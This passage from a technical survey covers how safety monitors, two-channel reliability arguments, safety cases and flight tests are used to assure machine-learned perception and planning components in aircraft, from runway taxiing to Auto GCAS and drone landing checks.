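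Whether a monitor can detect every failure depends on how failure is defined. No perception monitor described so far comes close to detecting every wrong interpretation of an image. But if failure means the aircraft straying towards the pavement edge, a monitor with its own trustworthy position sensors could in principle detect every case, whatever error the network made. The collision-avoidance hybrid can also detect every failure within the range of its proof, if failure means disagreeing with the table. Designers therefore have a strong reason to define failure in terms of the aircraft's behaviour.

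Fenn and colleagues think separate hardware and partitioned software could keep the learned function from disabling the monitor, so the monitor would keep running if the network crashed or overran its memory. If a dirty lens made both fail, the condition that the learned function must not disable the monitor would still be met, because neither caused the other to fail. Only the requirement to detect every failure covers that case.

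The levels also don't provide the numbers used in the barrier calculation. Level A gives strong confidence that a monitor's code meets its requirements, but it doesn't measure what share of network errors those requirements catch.

### The possibly perfect channel

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way to justify multiplying two small probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free. The second channel was hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel could shut down the reactor.

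Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels gives the wrong probability that both fail, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each channel independently fails in a tenth of those and nowhere else. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 situations. Both fail once in 10,000 situations, but multiplying their overall failure probabilities gives once in a million.

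Littlewood and Rushby replace the second channel's failure probability with the probability that it is imperfect. A perfect channel is one that will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails, so it can fail only when the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. Whether the simple channel contains a flaw is a fixed fact about its design. It is the same in every situation, so it can't be more likely in the situations where the complex channel fails.
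3. The probability of both is therefore the product of the two probabilities.

Multiplying the complex channel's failure probability by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect gives a cautious bound, because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, which gives 10⁻⁵. They add another 10⁻⁵ for causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. In UK nuclear practice, the recommended minimum for common causes is 10⁻⁵. With that minimum, the total for two channels at 10⁻⁴ each would be about 10⁻⁵, although their product is 10⁻⁸.

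For a monitor that watches a continuously running component, the corresponding bound is

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

where F is the component's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from mechanisms they share. The formula suits learned components because F can come from ordinary testing. Developers could support a claim of 10⁻³ per hour for the network with 4,600 failure-free hours, then concentrate their proofs on a simple monitor.

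Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, thoroughly verified software. With F at 10⁻³ per hour, F × P is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per hour. If M is small, this could satisfy the limit for a major failure condition and, at best, the limit for a hazardous one. If the two parts share a lens that causes 1% of the errors, M is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the total again cannot fall below that rate.

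### Perfect at the wrong task

A monitor can work as specified and still cause harm. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40° per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

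Designers can also go wrong by suppressing false alarms. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005, two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor was supposed to warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Monitoring how the fuel was distributed between the tanks would probably have given a much earlier warning.

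The probability of perfection can't cover mistakes of this kind. How well a measured quantity reveals danger varies between situations, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability. This excludes most perception monitors from the perfection argument, because the signs they check may be least reliable on the images that the network finds hardest. Multiplying the probabilities is then as unjustified as it was for two fallible channels.

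A guard that checks the aircraft's position against a surveyed runway has a better claim because its program can be simple enough to prove correct. Its sensors still have errors, which need their own term in the calculation. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, has since extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

### How doubt adds up

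The multiplication also requires known probabilities, but in practice assessors have only beliefs about them. If a test failure makes an assessor doubt that the developers understood the requirements, the assessor becomes less confident in both channels.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, calculate how far multiplying two uncertain claims can understate the risk. In their example, an assessor is 95% confident that the complex channel fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that the simple channel's chance of imperfection is below 1%. Multiplying the two figures gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. But the assessor has a 5% doubt about each claim, and in the worst case both claims are wrong together and the system always fails. The guaranteed upper bound on the average failure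 probability is therefore about 0.05, half a million times higher than the multiplied figure.

More knowledge lowers the bound. If the assessor is certain that the two values can't exceed 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, the bound falls to 10⁻⁵. If the assessor is certain that the average of each belief is no higher than the claimed value, it falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Both conditions require certainty, which is hard to justify for a new kind of component.

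Assessors can also state a confidence level instead of an average. They then multiply the claims and add the doubts. For example, if they are 95% confident that one channel's value is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that the other's is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves a 15% chance that the 10⁻⁸ claim is wrong, which is high for a passenger aircraft.

Assessors often multiply deliberately pessimistic figures and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence between channels. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that, when one channel is possibly perfect, each figure must exceed the assessor's average estimate by one standard deviation for the pessimism to be enough. If each standard deviation is four times its average, the result is 25 times the product of the averages.

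Even a sound product can mislead if people read it as a rate that every aircraft will experience. A one-in-1,000 chance that a monitor is imperfect means that its design is probably flawless but that every aircraft in the fleet would share any flaw, not that the monitor fails on one flight in 1,000. In the worst case, the monitor would miss every failure, and a fleet flying a million hours a year with a component that fails at 10⁻³ per hour would have about 1,000 unprotected failures in its first year. The first few would probably reveal the flaw, but those aircraft would have had no working barrier.

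## How is the safety argument for a barrier built and kept valid in service?

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Standards such as DO-178C mainly specify what evidence developers should produce, without spelling out why that evidence makes an aircraft safe. SRI, a research institute in California, considers the explicit argument the main novelty of assurance cases. Developers can fit the argument to a particular system, which helps with learned components because there is no settled list of evidence for them.

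An assurance case has five kinds of part:

- A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the aircraft stays on the pavement".
- A strategy is the reasoning that divides a claim into smaller claims.
- Context is the set of conditions in which a claim applies, such as a particular runway or a maximum speed.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument uses without proving it.
- Evidence is whatever supports the smallest claims, such as test results, proofs and reviews.

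### A case for the taxiing monitor

The aircraft in the earlier example taxis at up to 10 m/s and may drift towards the pavement edge at up to 0.5 m/s. A monitor locates it with satellite and inertial sensors and a surveyed map, without using the camera. When the aircraft comes within 2.8 m of the edge, the monitor disconnects the network and applies the brakes.

The main claim is that no wheel leaves the pavement, whatever the network's output. The context is one runway, the speeds above, and a surface that allows braking at 2.5 m/s². The argument assumes the runway survey is accurate. Its strategy is to follow the intervention from detection to standstill, then look for causes that could defeat more than one step.

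| Claim | Evidence needed | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the aircraft within 0.5 s of its crossing the 2.8 m line | Position errors measured on this runway, timing tests, proof that the code matches the rule | Large position errors, for example from reflected satellite signals, may be too rare to appear in tests |
| The switch gives the brakes control within 0.1 s | Proof of the switching logic, tests with deliberately caused faults | A switch that nobody has needed for months may have failed unnoticed |
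| Braking stops the aircraft within 4 s and leaves it safe | Brake tests on wet and dry pavement with worn tyres, analysis of other traffic | The surface may be more slippery than in the tests, or another aircraft may be about to land |
| No single cause defeats detection, switching and braking together | Analysis of shared power, sensors, software, maps and weather | The analysis covers only the causes that somebody listed |

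Detection, switching and braking can each pass their own tests even though the main claim is false. Suppose a patch of ice halves the braking and lets a crosswind push the aircraft sideways at 1 m/s. The whole intervention then takes 8.6 s, and the aircraft drifts 8.6 m, about three times the distance the monitor allows. The safety case excludes ice from its stated context, but it also needs a claim, with its own evidence, that something prevents automatic taxiing on icy pavement.

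### The Overarching Properties

Developers who write their own argument also need to know what it must prove. In December 2015 the FAA brought together experts from industry and government to reduce the existing assurance objectives to a few general ones. The result was three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the written record of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and regulations demand.
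- Correctness: the system does what that record says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

The heading rule that He and colleagues first wrote sounded an alarm at 9°, but the engineers wanted one only after a lasting error above 10°. The rule therefore fails on intent, even though a program could follow it exactly and so have correctness. Innocuity is the difficult property for a neural network, because nobody can say which of its weights the requirements call for.

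In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) explains that a product with all three properties should deserve approval. He calls this an assumption because nobody has conclusively shown that the three are sufficient. His document is not official guidance. The working group first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but turned to explicit arguments after European case studies found deficiencies in those criteria in 2018.

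According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, reply that the abstraction is deliberate and that real projects already use the properties. One of their examples is a network that monitors the health of a flight recorder's backup battery. Its developers established innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. Daw and Holloway count this as a success because the method exposed the gap. The example supports using the properties to find missing evidence, but it does not yet support using them to gain approval.

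### GE Aerospace's runway alignment study

The battery monitor was a level D function, so its failure would have had only minor consequences. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a GE Aerospace study for the FAA, applies the properties to a harder case, an imaginary level A system. After touchdown, the system steers the aircraft's nose towards the runway centreline. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate network through a filter meant to reject unusual images. A flight management computer uses the networks' three estimates of offset and heading to command the autopilot.

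Paul and colleagues wrote one argument for each property. For intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the training data must match the conditions of use. They include the data because what the network learns from the images takes the place of detailed software requirements. For correctness, engineers must test the trained network, then test it again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. Both tests use a separate set of images the developers have not seen.

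For innocuity, Paul and colleagues gave up on tracing parts of the network to requirements. Instead, a safety assessment must identify how the network could contribute to an accident, and a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output must address each possibility. An ordinary wrong answer is therefore treated as a failure condition, even when the network is working as well as expected. Because a network can't detect its own error on an unfamiliar but normal image, they assigned part of the job of handling such errors to the flight management computer.

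They conclude that no part of the network can then have an unacceptable impact. That follows only if the assessment has found every failure condition, which they concede in a footnote is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments. The search for shared causes in the taxiing case has the same weakness.

The study has much less evidence than argument. Its network is the small one with 32 internal units from the 2020 stress-testing study, and it reads simulated images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. All the images came from a camera on the right wing, although the design also needs networks for the nose and left wing. The version trained on 179,327 images from all conditions had an average squared error of 2.7 to 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. This measure adds position and heading errors together, so it doesn't show how many metres off the position estimates were. Paul and colleagues did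 not collect evidence that each premise of their arguments holds, so they produced a template for a safety case rather than a finished one.

The template leaves much unresolved. For example, it requires the flight management computer to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If a shadow or a dark runway misleads two networks in the same way, their estimates agree and the computer announces nothing. The requirement also doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the training images were taken, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots with its nose 1° off line would move 5.4 m sideways before the announcement.

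An announcement also does not restore steering. In one version of the design, no human can take over, and Paul and colleagues classify both loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic. The requirement therefore replaces one catastrophic failure with another unless the aircraft has a fallback, which the study does not describe. They present the triple arrangement as a simple illustration and leave the main problems to future work: how to define an unusual image for the filter, how to test whether data are representative, how to assign a failure probability to a network, and how to detect its failures in operation.

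### Updating the argument from operational data

A safety case can become false after approval. Suppose an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so the operator lets the network steer a little longer before a doubtful estimate disengages it. No accident follows, and the change looks harmless. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the established term practical drift for this gradual loss of safety margin. Dynamic assurance is their name for maintaining justified confidence throughout service that the risk still matches the level regulators approved.

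Safety indicators can be attached to the events and barriers of a bow-tie diagram. Each indicator specifies what to count, a threshold, and the period or number of operations over which to count. The safety argument follows the structure of the diagram. A runway excursion is acceptably unlikely if the barriers work as well as stated and the threats are no more frequent than assumed, and each indicator checks one of those conditions. Barriers are needed far more often than aircraft leave runways, so barrier data can reveal a change before an accident does.

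Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility on a wet runway. If the centreline markings are obscured, a barrier called perception failover should disengage the network. All the numbers are illustrative. In 32 flight tests before service the failover worked 24 times, which gives an estimated success probability of 0.75. In ten later taxi operations, under the relaxed rule, it failed four times. Bayesian updating, which combines earlier knowledge with new data, here amounts to adding up the counts:

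(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30 / 42 ≈ 0.714

The same ten operations raise the estimated probability of obscured markings from 10/200, or 0.05, to 14/210, or 0.067. Putting both figures into the bow-tie model raises the probability of an excursion from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵, a risk ratio of 1.49. Both values fall in the same category of the risk matrix, so the category alone does not show the increase. Counting excursions would take a long time to show it, because excursions are still rare, at about one in 42,000 operations compared with one in 62,500 before.

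The operator then also lets the aircraft stray farther before emergency braking begins. The estimated probability that the braking succeeds drops to 0.96, and the probability of an excursion rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. That is 15 times the approved level and exceeds the safety target, although no aircraft has left the runway.

The operator needs to keep counting failures against the original rule. If the definition of a failed disengagement changed to match the relaxed practice, the indicator would not show that anything had slipped.

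The example also shows how easily the sums can go wrong. Denney and Pai count six of the ten operations as successes for the failover, which implies the aircraft needed it in all ten. But they count only four operations with obscured markings. If obscured markings are the only reason to use the failover, the two counts conflict.

| How often the markings were obscured | Failover success probability | Risk from this threat, relative to before |
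|---|---|---|
| Four times for the threat, ten for the barrier (as published) | 0.714 | 1.52 |
| Four times | 0.667 | 1.78 |
| Ten times | 0.714 | 2.18 |

Ten operations are also too few to distinguish drift from bad luck. A failover that still worked 75% of the time would fail at least four times in 22% of ten-operation samples. The indicator that Denney and Pai suggest allows two failures in ten, and an unchanged barrier would exceed that limit 47% of the time. An operator would need more data before acting on the indicator, or would have to accept many false alarms.

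Thresholds for particular conditions also need care. The overall target in the example is one excursion per million taxi operations, and a tenth of operations take place in the dusk conditions, so Denney and Pai allow one excursion per 100,000 dusk operations. That leaves none of the target for the other nine-tenths of the operations.

When an indicator shows that a claim has failed, somebody still has to repair the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews several frameworks that strengthen or weaken claims as evidence arrives, and finds that they do not directly address regenerating the argument automatically. Denney and Pai's method does not yet cover changes such as replacing a barrier.

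### Live estimates of risk and confidence

Denney and Pai's updates take place between flights. Other methods produce an estimate while the vehicle is moving. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, also start from a bow tie, but make each probability depend on the current weather, known faults and the outputs of runtime monitors. The calculation is

rate of next event = rate of threat × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × …

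The calculation takes about 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the monitors. In 600 runs with a simulated car, its estimates correlated strongly with collisions. Multiplying the barriers' probabilities assumes that the barriers share no failure modes, which is the hardest claim in the taxiing case to support. Measuring current conditions helps in part, because if rain weakens two barriers and a sensor detects the rain, both probabilities change. But the calculation misses any shared cause that no sensor detects, such as dirt on a lens.

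Assurance measures estimate confidence that a property holds, rather than the rate of an accident. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) distinguishes the assurance property, such as "the aircraft is within the required offset", from the assurance measure, the probability that the property holds. In a 2020 taxiing study, Asaadi and colleagues calculated the probability that the aircraft was truly within 2 m of the centreline.

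A dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time, computes the measure. It combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates of offset and heading, and the output of a monitor for unfamiliar images to assign a probability to each of nine ranges of true offset. The measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven ranges between 2 m left and 2 m right. The network can also forecast the measure about two seconds ahead, whereas an ordinary runtime monitor usually covers only the present.

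If the model estimates at least a 30% chance that the aircraft is beyond 2 m, the claim no longer holds. Engineers chose the 30% threshold by judgement, to balance the danger of an excursion against stopping too often. The system used the measure to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.

Asaadi and colleagues compared the model with the neural network's own estimates in simulated conditions that had not been used to build the model or the network. The table shows how many of the true violations of the 2 m limit each detected.

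| Network trained on | Tested in | Violations detected by the network | Violations detected by the model | Safe positions the model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |
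| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |

The most striking result came under overcast skies at 12:15 pm, when the network's output almost always indicated that the aircraft was within the limit. The model still detected nearly every violation, but it also rejected a fifth of the safe positions. Few of the monitors described so far separate right from wrong answers as well.

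Part of the model consists of 280 decision trees trained on images from the same simulated camera, so it is also a learned component, and a dirty lens could mislead both it and the network. The perfect scores come without sample sizes. They show that the model can sort safe positions from unsafe ones, but not that the aircraft is within the limit 95% of the time when the model gives a 95% probability. A rule that stops the aircraft at a 30% risk depends on those probabilities being accurate.

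### Estimating performance by situation

An average over all conditions can hide the few in which a component is dangerous, as with the network that was worse at dawn. To avoid this, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "foggy at dawn or dusk", and keeps a separate estimate for each. The data is meant to come partly from shadow mode, in which a component runs during normal operation without controlling anything.

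For a situation in which a detector finds s objects out of n, the estimate and its uncertainty are

estimated success rate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

The uncertainty is the weight that the starting guess of 50% still has in the estimate. It is 1 with no data and shrinks as observations accumulate. Herd and colleagues tried the method on a YOLOv12 object detector and a public set of road images. These are the results for detecting people.

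| Situation | People present | People found | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The pooled figure is precise but gives almost no information about fog. An engineer who saw only that figure would have no reason to restrict the system, while the separate estimates suggest keeping it out of fog at dawn and dusk or collecting more data in those conditions. Herd and colleagues can also combine the situations into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this estimate is also 65.3%, but it has about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations.

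If the system is unsure of its situation, it splits each observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% chance of rain, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy estimate and 0.2 to the dry one. This is sensible, but mistakes about the situation still distort the estimates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into the foggy-dawn category, the estimate for fog rose visibly because there were so few real observations to outweigh them.

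The method has been tried on cars but not on aircraft, and its value for taxiing would depend on the choice of situations. Dividing TaxiNet's runs by weather and time of day would probably have exposed the failures in early light and on shadowy clear afternoons. However, it would have spread the failures at the runway crossing over every category, unless position along the runway was also a condition. Adding conditions leaves less data in each situation, and ten yes-or-no conditions already make 1,024 combinations. The formula also treats each person as an independent trial, although several of the 22 people in fog may have been in the same picture. Old results never lose weight, so the estimate can lag when a component's performance gets worse.

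### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise", according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the same accident to illustrate a culture in which people write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

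The safety researcher Nancy Leveson traces part of the problem to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins examine the objections to safety cases and accept confirmation bias as a credible one, but they reject others, such as the complaint that developers only ever write the case at the end of a project.

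One remedy is to record doubts in the safety case. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false, and the developers must answer it or admit that it remains open. In the taxiing case, a defeater for the detection claim might be that a nearby hangar reflects satellite signals and shifts the measured position by 2 m. Answering it takes measurements beside the hangar, which a team looking only for support might never have made. Denney and Pai mention an approach that goes further and derives operational monitors from the defeaters. But people writing a safety case can record only the doubts that occur to them, so the remedy works better when someone else looks for defeaters.

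Independent review has a long history in aviation software. In slides on assurance cases, Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives in DO-178C for level A software, 33 of which must be checked by someone other than the developer. At level D, only 5 of 26 require this independence. A safety case gives an independent reviewer more to challenge than a list of completed objectives does, because it states the reasoning. The reviewer still needs enough time and knowledge of machine learning, and the standing to reject the case. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this dependence on the regulatory culture among the main criticisms of safety cases.

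In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in an argument and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually supported their proposals with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases.

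Rushby sees a reason to keep trying to measure confidence: if the evidence for level A is convincing, the smaller amounts required at levels B to D must be less so, and a measure would show how much confidence is lost. Asaadi and colleagues measure the aircraft's behaviour rather than people's opinion of the argument, which avoids one weakness of the older proposals. Denney and Pai acknowledge that estimates of very rare events are open to doubt, and regard the risk ratio as a step towards avoiding the problem because it needs only a comparison with the approved level. The ratio is still sensitive to the model, as the conflicting counts in their example show. A ratio of 1.5 is therefore a good reason to investigate a barrier, but not enough to conclude that the risk has risen by exactly half.

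The broadest criticism of safety cases is that hardly anyone has shown that they prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues reply that for most safety activities, too, it is still unknown whether they work and are worth their cost. That is a fair defence of safety cases relative to the alternatives, but developers still have no direct evidence that writing one will make a barrier more reliable. They can check whether the work changed the design, for instance by adding a block on taxiing in icy conditions that nobody had planned until the argument required it.

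## What have flight tests and operational use shown?

The automatic safety barrier with the best service record keeps fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Its designers built it to guard against human error rather than neural network errors. Barriers around machine-learned components have so far flown mainly in tests, often with a pilot ready to take over.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it through nearly three decades of research. Flight tests on an F-16 began in 2009, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and the system entered service in 2014.

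Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, breaks ground-collision avoidance into five steps:

1. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape now.
2. Predict the threat, which here is the terrain along that path.
3. Decide whether the aircraft has to evade, and whether the threat is lethal.
4. Fly the escape manoeuvre.
5. Notify the pilot.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the manoeuvre as a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up. The monitor therefore works like the simulated recoveries described earlier, with a terrain map defining the unsafe states.

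Suppose a jet is diving at 30° over flat ground at 200 m/s, losing 100 m of height every second. It takes one second to roll upright and loses 100 m in that time. If the pull-up then curves the path upwards at 4 g, the radius is 200² / 39.2 ≈ 1,020 m, and the jet loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m. With a 50 m margin for errors in the map and the measured position, the system has to act at about 290 m, less than three seconds before impact.

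The system limits nuisance activations mainly by acting this late. A pilot who pulls out just as hard at 400 m never triggers it. If it acted three seconds earlier, at about 590 m, it would interrupt many dives that the pilot had under control. But acting late leaves little room for error, since a one-second delay would use up 100 m of height, twice the 50 m margin. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system prompts the pilot before it takes over and returns control afterwards. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it.

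The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the latest official count, on AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. In one save, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and he survived. The U.S. Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to its article *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

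These saves are real accidents avoided, a record no other barrier in this field can match. But a count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent, unnecessary activations, and the hours flown. AFRL also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying into terrain and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The saves alone can't establish the 98% figure. Even with no failures, it would take 228 saves to show a success rate of at least 98% with 99% confidence.

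Much of the design would carry over to a learned autopilot, because the switching logic doesn't depend on who or what is flying, but the barrier may be less independent of a network than of a pilot. A pilot fainting doesn't affect the terrain map or the navigation system, whereas errors in the navigation data can make both the barrier and a network that steers by the same data fail together. Pilots also need Auto GCAS very rarely, and a network might need it much more often, so the same miss rate would lead to more accidents. A network may also repeat its mistake if it gets control back with similar inputs, whereas a pilot who has just had a fright usually flies differently afterwards.

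### Taxiing with a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer et al., 2020) reports how a team led by the avionics company Collins Aerospace put a safety barrier around a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline. The team used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes four monitors.

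| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the measured velocity to track the sideways position | Whenever it is available and accurate enough |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When the satellite estimate is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations from the last good position | When neither of the others is available |
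| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, then commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

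The slow command is the most useful idea in the design. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft halts on the runway less often. In the earlier braking example, halving the taxi speed cut the sideways distance needed from 2.3 m to 1.3 m. If a monitor can only stop the aircraft, its designers have to trade the risk of stopping too early against the risk of stopping too late. Slowing the aircraft first is a less disruptive way to handle mild uncertainty.

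To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the monitors slowed or halted the aircraft and kept it safe. He does not report the number of runs, missed violations or needless halts, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together against a large, known defect, but not how reliably they do so.

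The monitors are also less independent than they look. An error of 0.05 m/s in the satellite velocity becomes a position error of 1.5 m after 30 seconds, so the system uses the computer-vision estimate to reset the satellite position. If the vision software follows the wrong line where two runways cross, the reset passes that error to the satellite monitor, and the inertial monitor may start from the same wrong position.

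### A learned planner in the air

In *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance* (2022), Cofer and colleagues turned to a network that plans a route around another aircraft. Boeing had trained the network by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) reports about a million practice encounters in a simple two-dimensional simulator, equal to three years of flying. The simulator limited turns to 3° per second, and the test aircraft, a Cessna 208 Caravan, can manage 5°, so it should be able to fly the network's routes.

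The system takes less than 60 milliseconds to produce a route of 20 waypoints spaced 20 seconds apart. It is easier to guard than a network that moves the controls directly, because trusted software can check the whole route before the aircraft follows it.

The planner needs that check. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues consider the 2% failure rate too high for the planner to work alone and call for an added safety layer. In most of the failures, the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. A backup planner would also be of little use in those cases, so the barrier has to be an earlier alert.

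*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the safety layer. The network and a backup planner each propose a route. Other software predicts the paths of the intruder and the test aircraft under each proposal, assesses whether the two stay well clear of each other, and selects a route. Cofer also lists cases for a version that handles several objects, with different encounter geometries, a moving weather cell and a deliberately defective network.

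The check depends on an accurate prediction of the intruder's path. If the check assumes that the intruder will hold its course, the prediction can be wrong within a minute, because an intruder turning at 3° per second can reverse direction in that time, with more than five minutes of the route still ahead. Cofer's cases include replanning to extend the period that the assessment covers. As in the ACAS Xu designs, a false position broadcast by the intruder could mislead every part of the system.

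Boeing demonstrated the planner live in 2021 near Moses Lake, Washington. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, the abstract of a talk on a flight demonstration of this kind, presents runtime assurance as a guarantee that there is no unintended behaviour. That claim is too strong unless "unintended" covers only what the assessment checks, because a route can keep well clear of traffic and still be wrong in some other way.

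Cofer reports that analysis on the ground with Marabou, a network verifier, confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. The analysis also showed, unexpectedly, that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which a handful of flights could easily have missed.

Conventional collision avoidance is also being tested in civil flights. *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, April 2026) reported flights of a system based on the FAA's ACAS X algorithm, with remote pilots and simulated traffic.

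### Looking for people on a landing pad

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has published more measurements than either of these projects. Torens and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone as a stand-in for an air taxi that must not land if anyone is on the pad. A network searched the images from a downward-facing camera for people, and separate monitors checked whether the conditions were inside the operational design domain (ODD):

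- height between 20 and 50 m above the ground, calculated from the satellite altitude and a terrain map
- speed up to 10 m/s
- camera within 10° of vertical
- position inside one of four overlapping areas of the airfield

Another monitor checked the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of each image. A safety switch treated the network's answer as trustworthy only if all the monitors agreed.

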